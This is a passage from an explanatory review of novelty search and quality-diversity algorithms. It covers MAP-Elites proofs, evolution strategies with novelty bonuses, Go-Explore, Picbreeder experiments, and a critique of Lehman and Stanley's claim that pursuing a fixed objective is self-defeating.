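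Tuning may have favoured surprise search, because Gravina and colleagues tried six settings per maze for novelty search and about four times as many for surprise search. They avoided this problem in a second test by keeping the settings fixed across 60 randomly generated mazes, running each method 50 times per maze.

Surprise search succeeded in more runs than novelty search on 40% of these mazes and in fewer on 8%. Novelty search did better than fitness-based search on 40% and worse on 15%. The average numbers of evaluations were much closer together than on the hand-built mazes: 71,865 for surprise search, 76,225 for novelty search and 84,398 for fitness-based search. Ignoring the goal therefore gave a modest advantage on mazes not designed to be deceptive. Mazes on which fitness-based search often failed were also harder for the other two methods.

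### Where novelty alone falls short

The early successes came from tasks with a limited range of possible behaviours. Cuccu and Gomez (2011), in *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, tried a task with a much larger space of solutions and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. This result fits the failure of novelty search on the hard maze with two outer walls removed. They also tried to improve fitness-based search by using novelty to keep the population varied.

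Irrelevant details in the behaviour description can also enlarge the space of behaviours. In Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid test, adding two irrelevant points to the description made 21 of 70 runs fail. The biped's description also included some irrelevant information, because walking with the same gait in a different direction counts as new behaviour but covers no more distance. Novelty search still worked in the 2011 experiment, but the experiment does not show how much this information affected its performance.

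By contrast, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task* reports that NEAT with an ordinary fitness score beat novelty search by a substantial margin in every experiment. The paper appears to be a student project and is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2011 result holds for every walking task.

Mixtures of novelty and fitness did better than either alone in the six-maze comparison by Gomes and colleagues. The two most successful methods were a sum that gave novelty and fitness equal weight and an algorithm that treated them as separate objectives. These two did not differ significantly, and both succeeded in significantly more runs than novelty alone. But a sum that put 75% of the weight on novelty was little better than novelty alone. So a reward that misleads a search when used alone can still contain useful information.

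### Search guided by language models

In some recent evolutionary systems, a language model replaces random mutation. The program gives the model a few good solutions with their scores and prompts it to write a better one. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 language models in this role, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The eight tasks included planning routes between cities, improving prompts, finding equations that fit data and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each model had two runs of 30 generations per task, which produced 72,000 candidate solutions in total.

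Zhang and colleagues defined a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. Neither average novelty nor novelty in the first generation predicted a run's final score. The best predictor was the breakthrough rate, or how often a run improved on its best score so far. It explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as the model's ability to solve the task without evolution did.

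This relationship partly follows from the setup. All models started a task with the same initial solutions, and a run's final score is the shared starting score plus all its improvements, so a run with no breakthroughs must end at the starting score. The finding is still informative because a few large jumps could have added up to more than many small steps, though they usually didn't in these experiments.

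In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a model's candidates with candidates from a second model, which was about as good at solving the task directly but worse at refining solutions. As the share of replacements rose, final scores fell sharply on a route-planning task and a packing task, and less consistently on a prompt task. This is stronger evidence for the value of small improvements, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

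Generations with more novel candidates were more likely to produce a breakthrough, but only if the candidates stayed fairly close together. Models that kept switching between distant kinds of solution produced highly novel candidates but made little progress.

These results don't show how well selection for novelty works, because the program recorded how novel the candidates were but chose parents by fitness from the top 20% of the population. A novel but low-scoring candidate therefore had almost no chance of becoming a parent, whereas novelty search is designed to keep such candidates as possible stepping stones. Testing it would require running the same models on the same tasks and choosing parents by novelty.

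## Combining novelty with the objective

Novelty search keeps low-scoring candidates that may lead to better solutions but doesn't improve their performance on the task, while selecting by fitness improves performance but discards those candidates. Gomes and colleagues tested mixtures of novelty and fitness on six mazes, and the mixtures beat novelty alone. There are also several ways to use both signals without adding them.

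### Five ways to use both signals

The four robots on the small map with the U-shaped wall show how the methods differ. The last column shows how many of each robot's two nearest neighbours have a lower distance reward than it does.

| Robot | Where it stopped | Distance reward | Novelty | Neighbours beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dead end | −3.00 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 2 | One cell before the dead end | −4.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
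| 3 | Start | −6.00 | 2.12 | 0 |
| 4 | On the way round the wall | −5.39 | 2.24 | 1 |

A weighted sum adds the two scores, usually after replacing each with its rank so that the score with larger numbers doesn't dominate. With equal weights, robots 1 and 4 tie for first place, and any extra weight on novelty puts robot 4 ahead.

Treating reward and novelty as two separate objectives removes the need for a weight. The algorithm prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores. Robot 1 beats robot 2 on both and robot 4 beats robot 3 on both, so robots 1 and 4 remain.

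A designer can also search for novelty only among solutions that meet a minimum standard. Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, mention this approach and note that the threshold can be fixed in advance or change during the search. With a minimum reward of −5.5, robot 4 is the most novel robot that qualifies. Raising the minimum to −5 excludes robot 4 and leaves robot 1, in the dead end, as the most novel. A deceptive reward makes the threshold hard to set because the useful candidate may score well below those in the trap.

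Local competition compares rewards only among similar behaviours. *Quality Diversity* describes the original 2011 version, which has two objectives, novelty and the share of nearby behaviours that a candidate beats on reward. This again favours robots 1 and 4. In a larger population, a robot on the way round the wall would mostly compete with others on the same route, not with those in the dead end. In its first test, the method produced simulated creatures with many different bodies and ways of walking in a single run.

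MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, uses a grid instead of neighbours. It divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. If every position on the map is a cell, MAP-Elites keeps all four robots. Researchers call MAP-Elites and local competition quality-diversity algorithms because both look for a good solution of every kind. By contrast, according to *Quality Diversity*, methods that combine novelty with a global fitness score still concentrate their search for quality where fitness is already highest.

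### MAP-Elites on the four-bit trap

MAP-Elites is short enough to run by hand:

1. Choose a behaviour description and divide its range into cells.
2. Make some random solutions and put each in its cell, keeping the better one if two share a cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, with equal probability, and make a mutated copy of its solution.
4. Put the copy in its own cell if that cell is empty or the copy scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise discard the copy.
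5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

In the four-bit trap, strings with zero, one, two, three and four ones score 3, 2, 1, 0 and 4 respectively. Grouping strings into cells by their number of ones gives five cells. Suppose the search starts with only 0000, where a hill climber gets stuck.

| Step | Parent | Copy | Score of copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 0100 | 2 | Fills the cell for one 1 |
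| 2 | 0000 | 0010 | 2 | Discarded, no better than 0100 |
| 3 | 0100 | 0110 | 1 | Fills the cell for two 1s |
| 4 | 0110 | 0111 | 0 | Fills the cell for three 1s |
| 5 | 0111 | 1111 | 4 | Fills the last cell |

Steps 1, 3 and 4 each produce a string with a lower score than its parent, so an algorithm that compares each copy with its parent would reject all three. MAP-Elites keeps them because their cells are empty. One of them, 0111, has the lowest score of any string and is the parent of the best one.

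If each bit flips with probability 1/4, MAP-Elites needs about 31 steps on average to get from 0000 to 1111. The (1+1) algorithm has to flip all four bits at once, which takes 256 steps on average.

Bossek and Sudholt proved that the advantage holds for longer strings. With one cell for each number of ones, MAP-Elites fills every cell for n-bit strings in O(n² log n) expected steps, whatever the score. If a string at the edge of the filled range has i ones, the algorithm picks it with probability at least 1/(n + 1) and flips exactly one of its ones with probability at least i/(en). The average wait for the next cell is therefore at most en(n + 1)/i steps, and summing these waits gives the bound. For 100 bits, the total is less than 300,000 steps. The (1+1) algorithm must flip the last four zeros at once to cross a gap of four, which takes about 260 million steps at the same length.

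### What the cells have to match

MAP-Elites found 1111 through its grid alone, without help from the trap's score. The algorithm fills an empty cell with any solution, and 1111 is the only string in its cell. The result therefore depends on a convenient choice of cells.

Bossek and Sudholt point out that their proof for such functions fails if the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped at some positions. Suppose they are swapped at the first and third positions of a four-bit trap. The best string is now 0101 and the deceptive one is 1010. Both have two ones, so they compete for the same cell. On four bits this is a small problem, because 0000 and 1111 are only two flips away from 0101. But on a 100-bit trap with half of the positions swapped, the best string in every other cell differs from the overall best in at least 50 positions. Once the cells hold those strings, mutation has to flip at least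 50 particular bits at once to reach the overall best.

Coarse cells also slow the search. If each cell covers k different numbers of ones, the bound grows to about n^(k + 1)/(4^k √k), and Bossek and Sudholt proved it is tight when the score counts the ones. With k = 2, the first cell holds strings with no ones or a single one, and the second holds strings with two or three. The second cell soon contains a string with three ones, because that scores higher, and the algorithm then has to flip two of them at once to fill the first cell.

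Coarse cells can also do more harm in MAP-Elites than in novelty search, which moves at random within a cell. This is because MAP-Elites keeps only the highest-scoring solution in each cell, and that solution may be far from the cell's border.

A grid also doesn't protect against deception inside a cell. If 20-bit strings are grouped by their number of ones, the cell for ten ones contains 184,756 strings. If the score among those strings leads away from the best one, MAP-Elites can get stuck in that cell like any other algorithm. Bossek and Sudholt note that finding the best solution in every cell can therefore take exponential time.

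### A guarantee for covering problems

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, studied problems in which the score does matter. They compared MAP-Elites with the (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps μ solutions and replaces the worst one whenever a new one is better. Both algorithms could hold the same number of solutions and used the same mutation. They differed only in that a new solution competed within its cell in MAP-Elites and with the whole population in the (μ+1) algorithm.

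The maximum coverage problem is to choose at most k of n sets that together cover as many elements as possible. When MAP-Elites has one cell for each number of chosen sets, it reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage in expected time of order n²(log n + k). Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio.

In the proof, MAP-Elites first reaches the empty selection by dropping sets one at a time. From any selection, adding some set closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible coverage. The algorithm needs at most about en² steps on average to pick the right parent and add that set. With k = 3, the gap shrinks to at most 2/3, then 4/9, then 8/27 of the best possible coverage, so the final selection reaches at least 70% of it. A selection of three sets covers much more than a selection of one but can't replace it, because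 the two are in different cells.

The (μ+1) algorithm can get stuck on a simple graph. Take 11 vertices on the left and 19 on the right, with an edge between every left vertex and every right one. The task is to choose 11 vertices that touch as many of the 209 edges as possible. All 11 left vertices together touch every edge, but 11 right vertices touch only 121. Replacing some of those right vertices with left ones gives these totals:

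| Vertices replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges touched | 121 | 119 | 119 | 121 | 125 | 209 |

A population consisting only of such selections can improve only by replacing at least four vertices at once, which requires flipping eight bits of particular kinds in one step. MAP-Elites avoids this trap by building up from smaller selections. The best single vertex is on the left, since it touches 19 edges instead of 11. The best pair is two left vertices, and the pattern continues up to all 11 left vertices.

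Qian and colleagues proved that the (μ+1) algorithm's expected time on graphs of this shape is exponential in n. But the proof relies on extremely unlikely starting populations, from which the algorithm takes so long that the average is exponential even if nearly every run finishes quickly. In the example, a random choice of 11 vertices includes about four left ones, and from there replacing a right vertex with a left one raises the score, so a typical run probably succeeds.

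Their second example is more damaging because the score itself leads an ordinary run into a trap, although the formal proof again uses a rare start. The set cover problem is to cover every element at the lowest cost. Here, one set covers all the elements at a cost of 2^n, and each of the other n − 1 sets covers a single element at a cost of 1. The score ranks every complete cover above every incomplete one. Almost all complete covers include the expensive set, and removing the cheap sets from them improves the score step by step. The search then ends with the expensive set alone, which it can improve only by flipping all n bits at once.

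For set cover, Qian and colleagues assigned each solution to a cell by the number of elements it covers. MAP-Elites then finds a cover that costs at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, where m is the number of elements. For 100 elements, that is a factor of about 5.6.

The two problems needed different cells, and in both cases the cells match the steps of a known greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful set at each step. The greedy algorithm gives the same guarantees with fewer evaluations. Bossek and Sudholt's proof for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight, similarly follows Kruskal's algorithm, with the number of separate pieces as the cell. The proofs therefore show how an archive can help, but a designer who knew enough to choose these cells could have used the simpler algorithm, although no such algorithm exists for most robot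 tasks.

### The price of a grid

MAP-Elites chooses cells without considering how promising they are, so it spends most of its evaluations on cells that don't lead to the goal. When the score is the number of ones in a string of n bits, the (1+1) algorithm takes on the order of n log n steps, while MAP-Elites with one cell per count takes n² log n. For 100 bits, MAP-Elites takes about 100 times as many steps, ignoring constants.

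The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of behaviour dimensions. The compass-direction description from *Quality Diversity* records one of four directions for each fifth of a run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. Recording the direction for each tenth would give 4¹⁰, or about a million. The experiments on the smallest maze allowed 250,000 evaluations, so most of those cells would have stayed empty.

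Filling the cells isn't enough either. In 3 of 20 runs on that maze, MAP-Elites filled all 1,024 cells, but many of those cells held robots that never left the main dead end. On the two harder mazes, MAP-Elites and local competition failed in the same way as novelty search. With directions alone, they made less progress than a search that maximised fitness, even though both methods also select for fitness.

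One modification of MAP-Elites lets each cell hold a second solution, which has a 30% chance of entering even if its score is lower. The search can then cross a dip in score within a cell. When solutions were described by their final position, the modified version made significantly more progress than ordinary MAP-Elites on both of the harder mazes.

A designer can also use two descriptions at once. For example, one who wants robots that face in many different directions can keep one grid for directions and another for final positions, and take parents equally from both. Methods that combined the two descriptions were among the best at finding a good robot for each pattern of directions. However, novelty search and local competition did better at solving the hardest maze with final position alone.

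### More novelty when progress stalls

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought these ideas to much larger neural networks than the early maze robots had. An evolution strategy tries many random variations of a network's weights and moves the weights towards the variations that scored best. Conti and colleagues scored each variation by:

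w × reward + (1 − w) × novelty

One way to combine novelty with reward is to rank the two scores separately and add the ranks, with weight w on reward and 1 − w on novelty. Three versions of this method set w differently. One used novelty alone (w = 0), and another weighted the two equally (w = 0.5). The third started with reward alone (w = 1), lowered w when the reward stopped improving, and raised it again when progress resumed. Each version trained five networks that shared one archive of past behaviors.

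In the main test, a simulated humanoid earned reward for the distance it covered in one direction. A small three-sided enclosure stood in its path, much like the U-shaped wall on the grid. The behaviour description was the humanoid's final position, and each method had ten runs.

With the plain evolution strategy, the humanoid walked into the enclosure and stayed there in every run. With novelty alone, it got around the enclosure but covered distance slowly. Weighting novelty and reward equally worked better than using either alone, and changing the weight during training worked best. With the changing weight, the humanoid also walked into the enclosure at first, but when the reward stalled, the weight on novelty increased until the humanoid got out. Training could then focus on distance again.

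Part of the gain may come from using five networks. When some of them ended in the enclosure, they made that area less novel, which pushed the others elsewhere. Conti and colleagues didn't separate this effect from that of the novelty score.

On a humanoid task without the enclosure, the plain strategy earned more than novelty alone or equal weights, while the changing weight cost nothing measurable. They also tested 12 Atari games, with five runs per method. These are the median scores on some of them:

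| Game | Reward only | Novelty only | Equal weights | Changing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 |
| Alien | 3,284 | 1,125 | 2,186 | 4,846 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting novelty and reward equally beat the plain strategy on all five games where the plain strategy had settled on a poor policy early, including Frostbite and Seaquest, but generally did worse on the other games. In Seaquest, the plain strategy learned to dive to the bottom, shoot fish and never come up for air. Surfacing interrupts the scoring but allows a much longer game.

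The changing weight failed on Seaquest because it changed too slowly. It moved by 0.05 every 50 generations, so in a run of 200 generations it could fall only to about 0.8. When Conti and colleagues adjusted it every 10 generations, the method performed as well as using equal weights. A designer therefore still has to choose how long to wait before treating a plateau as a local optimum.

The Atari results also depended on unusually complete information about each game. The behaviour description recorded all 128 numbers in the game's memory at every step. The trained policies saw only the screen, so this record was needed only during training, but few tasks outside simulation offer one as complete even then.

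Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, also placed a wall between an agent and its goal and penalised the agent at every step for its distance from the goal. They tested two agents, a moving point and a four-legged robot that first had to learn to walk. With the wall in place, a plain evolution strategy didn't even learn to make the robot walk forward.

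Pacchiano and colleagues' method rewards a policy for behaving differently from its predecessor, comparing the full distributions of their outcomes. Suppose one policy always stops at position 0, while another stops at −3 half the time and at +3 the other half. Their average positions are the same, but the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far one policy's outcomes would have to move to match the other's, is 3. Pacchiano and colleagues compared their method with Conti and colleagues' equal-weight version and with a policy-gradient method that explores by adding noise to the network. Over five runs each, only the new method reached the goal with both agents.

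### Archives of places, programs and agents

Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in its final form in 2021, keeps an archive of places instead of complete policies. The agent picks a place from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. If it finds a new place, or a better route to a known one, it updates the archive.

On a 100-step combination lock with ten actions and one good state per step, an agent that always starts from the beginning and acts at random succeeds on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Suppose an agent with an archive instead picks at random one of the good states it has reached, returns there and tries one random action. It gets further only if it picks the furthest state and the right action, so reaching the end takes on average 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 50,000 attempts. A small reward for mistakes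 doesn't change this figure, because the reward doesn't affect where the agent returns.

Returning is easy in a simulator that can save and restore its state. Elsewhere the agent has to learn a policy for getting back, which is harder when the same actions can have different results. As with MAP-Elites, the designer also has to decide which situations count as the same place. In Atari games, Go-Explore can do this with shrunken screen images. It far exceeded earlier scores on Montezuma's Revenge, where all of Conti and colleagues' methods scored zero.

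AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs and stores the scored programs in a database that borrows from MAP-Elites and from methods with several separate populations. In one ablation, the language model was given the same initial program every time, and the results were worse. This suggests that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show that keeping an archive helps, because a hill-climber that always modifies the best program so far would also build on earlier programs.

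The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. High-scoring agents are more likely to become parents, but lower-scoring ones can too. When the developers removed the archive and always modified the most recent agent, the system improved much less. This is closer to the relevant test, but a system that always continues from the latest agent inherits the damage from a bad change, whereas a hill-climber would return to the best agent so far. Comparing the full system with such a hill-climber on the same number of evaluations would show the benefit of keeping low scorers more clearly.

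### Sharing discoveries between tasks

An archive built for one task may also help with another. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration*, Velez and Clune moved robots that had solved the hard maze into a larger one. The robots evolved by novelty search covered significantly more of the new maze than random networks did, and novelty search worked faster when it started from them. Robots evolved by maximising fitness transferred about equally well but were much harder to obtain, since it took 306 runs to get 50 that solved the first maze.

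Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, run novelty search on two related tasks at once. They sometimes test a candidate from one task on the other, and do so more often if earlier transfers produced new behaviours. They also push new candidates away from the network weights that either search has recently tried, so that the two searches don't duplicate each other.

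They tested it on three pairs of deceptive mazes, with ten runs per pair. The table adds up the results for all six mazes.

| Method | Successful searches out of 60 |
|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 7 |
| MAP-Elites with a stronger search method | 6 |
| Novelty search, each maze separately | 30 |
| Novelty search with transfer | 44 |
| Transfer and repulsion | 58 |
| Transfer, repulsion and adjusted transfer rate | 59 |

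Transfer and repulsion each added 14 successes, while adjusting the transfer rate added only one. The adjustment mattered more in an artificial test where the two tasks had no useful solutions in common. Novelty search alone found about 1,130 distinct behaviours per task in that test, but adding transfer at a fixed rate reduced this to about 640. Adding repulsion raised it to about 1,170, and adjusting the rate raised it further to about 1,290.

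MAP-Elites did badly on these mazes even though it described behaviour by final position, as novelty search did. One likely reason is that it picks every filled cell equally often, rather than favouring those at the edge of the explored area. Its measure of quality also helped little, because robots that stop in the same small cell are all about equally far from the goal. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining novelty with the objective, because the methods also stored solutions in different kinds of archive, and the novelty searches generated candidates with a more sophisticated algorithm than ordinary MAP-Elites uses.

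Liu and colleagues also added reward to their method, adjusting the weight on novelty as Conti and colleagues had. They trained simulated walking and hopping robots under two levels of gravity or friction. The full method improved fastest on three of the four tasks and came just behind the version with a fixed transfer rate on the fourth.

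## The argument that pursuing a fixed objective defeats itself

Novelty search beat a distance reward in the hard maze and on the walking robot. Its inventors, Lehman and Stanley, make a much broader claim in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), where they propose that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves". Their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, applies the idea to invention, science and careers. If they are right, careful reward design can't remove deception from the problems people most want to solve.

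### The premises

The argument has four steps:

1. An ambitious goal lies well beyond anything available now, so reaching it requires stepping stones.
2. The stepping stones rarely resemble the goal.
3. An objective rewards candidates for resembling the goal.
4. A search that follows the objective therefore discards the stepping stones and ends at a local optimum.

The four-bit trap and the hard maze are enough to establish the modest claim that pursuing a fixed objective is self-defeating for some objectives. The strong claim is that this is true of most ambitious objectives.

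According to FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* argues that great achievements become less likely when they are made objectives, and that the best way to reach them is to have no objective at all. The book makes an exception for goals that are only one stepping stone away.

The four premises don't support that advice. If pursuing a goal directly fails, ignoring it may fail too. Lehman and Stanley warn in the 2011 chapter that novelty search "is no panacea" and isn't guaranteed to find any particular goal. They suggest that a search can either reach a specific, fairly modest goal or discover many interesting things that nobody asked for. On that view, someone who stops using a goal to guide the search may also have to give up on reaching it.

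### Pictures bred without a target

Much of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then filled the next screen with their mutated offspring. Visitors could publish a picture or continue evolving someone else's. Each picture came from its own small neural network, which calculated every pixel's colour from the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre. NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, changed the networks and gradually enlarged them.

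Picbreeder as a whole had no target. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that more than 1,000 people used it in seven years. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, use an archive of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestors. Some of the pictures look like faces, cars or butterflies, but their ancestors often look like something else. One line of descent goes from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The best-known picture, a skull, took 74 generations and descends from pictures that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

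A row of four pixels shows how selecting for a target could have eliminated such ancestors. Suppose the target is 1001, with bright pixels at both ends. The picture 1000 matches three pixels and 0110 matches none, so a search that rewards resemblance keeps 1000 and discards 0110. But 0110 is symmetric like the target, and in some networks changing the sign of a single weight would invert it and produce 1001.

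### Six pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, made each of six Picbreeder pictures a target for the same algorithm. A program replaced the human visitor and selected networks by how closely their pictures matched the target's grey values and the differences between neighbouring pixels. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of 15. A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75 out of 1.

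| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that succeeded | Median generations when successful | Connections, original | Connections, re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 965 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 2,320 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

The algorithm could draw these pictures, since it had already done so. The score could also guide an easier search. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the Simple picture, so that the program only had to find five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

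Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate method of comparing pictures would do even worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would score even lower. The one successful Eye run did pass through pictures that resembled the target, and it took about 400 times as many generations as the original.

They also argue that a target makes evolution assemble a picture piece by piece, which leaves needlessly large networks, but the evidence for this is weaker. The final networks they print, from half of the runs, have between 15 and 34 connections whatever the target, while the originals range from 5 to 75. The extra connections in the Simple and Crescent networks may therefore reflect the size that this setup tends to produce. The printed Skull networks had only 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original. A control with randomly chosen parents could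 separate the effect of the target from NEAT's ordinary growth.

### Successes chosen after the fact

The table also makes the two searches look more comparable than they are. The Simple picture was a random network from the first generation, so nobody discovered it by following their interests. Producing some random picture is easy, but reproducing a particular one is hard with or without a target. The same is true to a lesser degree of the Skull, which Woolley and Stanley chose after it had turned out well. The visitors who bred it could have stopped at many other pictures.

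The figure of 74 generations also leaves out most of the search. At 15 pictures per generation, it covers only the 1,110 pictures on the line that led to the Skull. If each published picture took about 20 generations, roughly the average session, visitors to the site saw about three million pictures. Picbreeder therefore found a gallery of interesting pictures with about as much searching as one failed automated run, which examined up to 4.5 million. That is impressive, but no one had set a skull as the target for Picbreeder's search.

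Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch. They answer that what needs explaining is Picbreeder's steady supply of interesting pictures, not any single picture. This is a good defence of searching without a target when almost any discovery will do, but it doesn't establish that the target made the Skull harder to reach. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the search without a target many times and count how often a skull appeared.

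### The same target with a different learner

Matching a picture pixel by pixel is deceptive for some learners but not others. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started with the networks that originally produced the Picbreeder skull, a butterfly and an apple. They converted each one into an equivalent network with regular layers and many more possible connections, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the original image. After 100,000 updates, the networks matched their targets almost perfectly. But when the researchers kept the skull network's original sparse wiring, all three training runs got stuck in local optima.

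Woolley and Stanley had concluded that the failures came from making the pictures objectives, not from the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues' result suggests that the algorithm mattered too. NEAT and the sparse network could not reach a fixed target, but a network with more connections to adjust could. Earle and colleagues also cite earlier work in which quality-diversity search helped with Picbreeder targets that single-objective search had failed to reach.

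Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in how the networks draw the skull. Each neuron responds to every pixel position, so its output can be displayed as a picture. In the original network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the copy, the neurons' pictures are irregular patches, symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing a weight distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the original network's organisation a unified factored representation and the copy's a fractured entangled one.

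This would be a drawback even when a search reaches its objective, because a badly organised network may be harder to build on. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained both kinds of network on part of a picture, for example to open and close the skull's mouth, and measured the damage to the rest. The Picbreeder networks showed less damage in four such tasks, but both kinds were badly damaged when the new picture had an X painted on one side of the skull.

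The four tasks favoured the Picbreeder networks because the altered pictures came from changing one of those networks' weights. The Picbreeder networks also had an advantage with two altered skulls from an image-editing model, although some other edited pictures worked less well.

The lack of a target may not be what gave the Picbreeder networks their structure. They also grew from small networks, had sparse wiring, and evolved under the eyes of people who like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues say that they don't aim to show that Picbreeder's search is superior to conventional training. Two later studies improved the internal structure while keeping the target fixed:

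- Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. It worked only within a narrow range of depths, and none of the networks became as well organised as the Picbreeder originals.
- Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first for being easy to compress as well as for matching its target. This made the butterfly network more regular. In a separate test on modular division, the method cut the training needed to solve unseen problems by a factor of about 12.

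Lehman and Stanley co-wrote the second study, which concludes that open-ended search may not be necessary for well-organised networks after all.

### A reward that never misleads

The third premise says that an objective rewards resemblance, but it doesn't have to. A designer could instead reward each state by its true value under the best policy, which is also the ideal shaping potential. If actions have predictable results and the goal pays 10, a state n moves away has a value of 10 × γ^(n − 1). On the line of six positions from the start, with γ = 0.9, the two scores compare as follows:

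| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| True value | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The true value rises with every step towards the goal and, like walking distance, can guide a search to any reachable goal. For the Skull, a doughnut likely to lead to a skull would score higher than a skull-like smudge that wasn't. The search therefore goes wrong because of the proxy used in place of the true value, not because of the goal itself.

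Woolley and Stanley made part of this point earlier, writing that designing an effective fitness function amounts to knowing the stepping stones in advance. Computing the true value generally requires solving the task first, as does computing the ideal potential.

But an approximation is often enough. Walking distance can guide a robot around a wall without any prior training, and practice on easier goals can reveal which states are promising. The strong claim is therefore true only if, for most ambitious goals, nobody can estimate the value of the stepping stones well enough to follow them. Experiments that score pictures by resemblance to a target can't settle this, since they test only one crude estimate.

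### People as judges

Picbreeder had no overall target, but its visitors had preferences and sometimes goals. Woolley and Stanley report that visitors who came to breed something specific often found the site frustrating, which suggests that such goals didn't produce most of the successes. But a person who keeps a symmetric picture because it might become a face is using knowledge of what faces look like. That judgement may estimate a picture's value better than any formula for resemblance.

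Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and had a vision-language model choose the pictures in place of people, without giving it a target. The model often published dozens of near-copies of the same form. On a measure of visual variety, the human archive scored 0.681, the model in its standard setup 0.614, and a program that chose at random 0.612. Giving the model 1,000 different personalities raised its score to 0.665, but 10–20% of the pictures in archives with many personalities were noisy patterns. Evidently, removing the target is not enough to produce an archive like the human one.

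Human guidance also improves novelty search. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, let a person pick promising robots in the deceptive mazes and use novelty search to generate variations on them. This was three to four times as fast as novelty search alone. They describe the process as free of explicit objectives, but a person watching the robots can notice that one has found a way round a wall, which straight-line distance to the goal doesn't measure. They also acknowledge that the interpretation of the Picbreeder failures is controversial.

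### Fixed objectives that have worked

In their 2011 chapter, Lehman and Stanley accept that no method can cure deception in general, and cite David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, all search methods that never repeat a candidate perform equally well when averaged over every possible scoring function. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, every order of opening them takes two tries on average. The theorem rules out any universal cure, including novelty search. But real tasks are not a random sample of all possible scoring functions, so a designer can't use the theorem to choose a method for them.

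Large language models are harder to reconcile with the strong claim, because they learn mostly by predicting the next word of existing text, which is a fixed objective, and they have become very capable. Kumar and colleagues describe an early example in which GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, while its successor, GPT-4, handled both. They don't dispute the improvement, but they ask whether GPT-4 had learned a single method of counting or merely covered more cases.

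A defender of the strong claim could say that next-word prediction is a different kind of objective, because it doesn't describe the abilities that people value in these models. Lehman and Stanley say something similar about natural evolution, which favours reproduction but has produced flight and intelligence. This distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, because it allows that a fixed objective can lead to ambitious results as long as it doesn't describe them directly.

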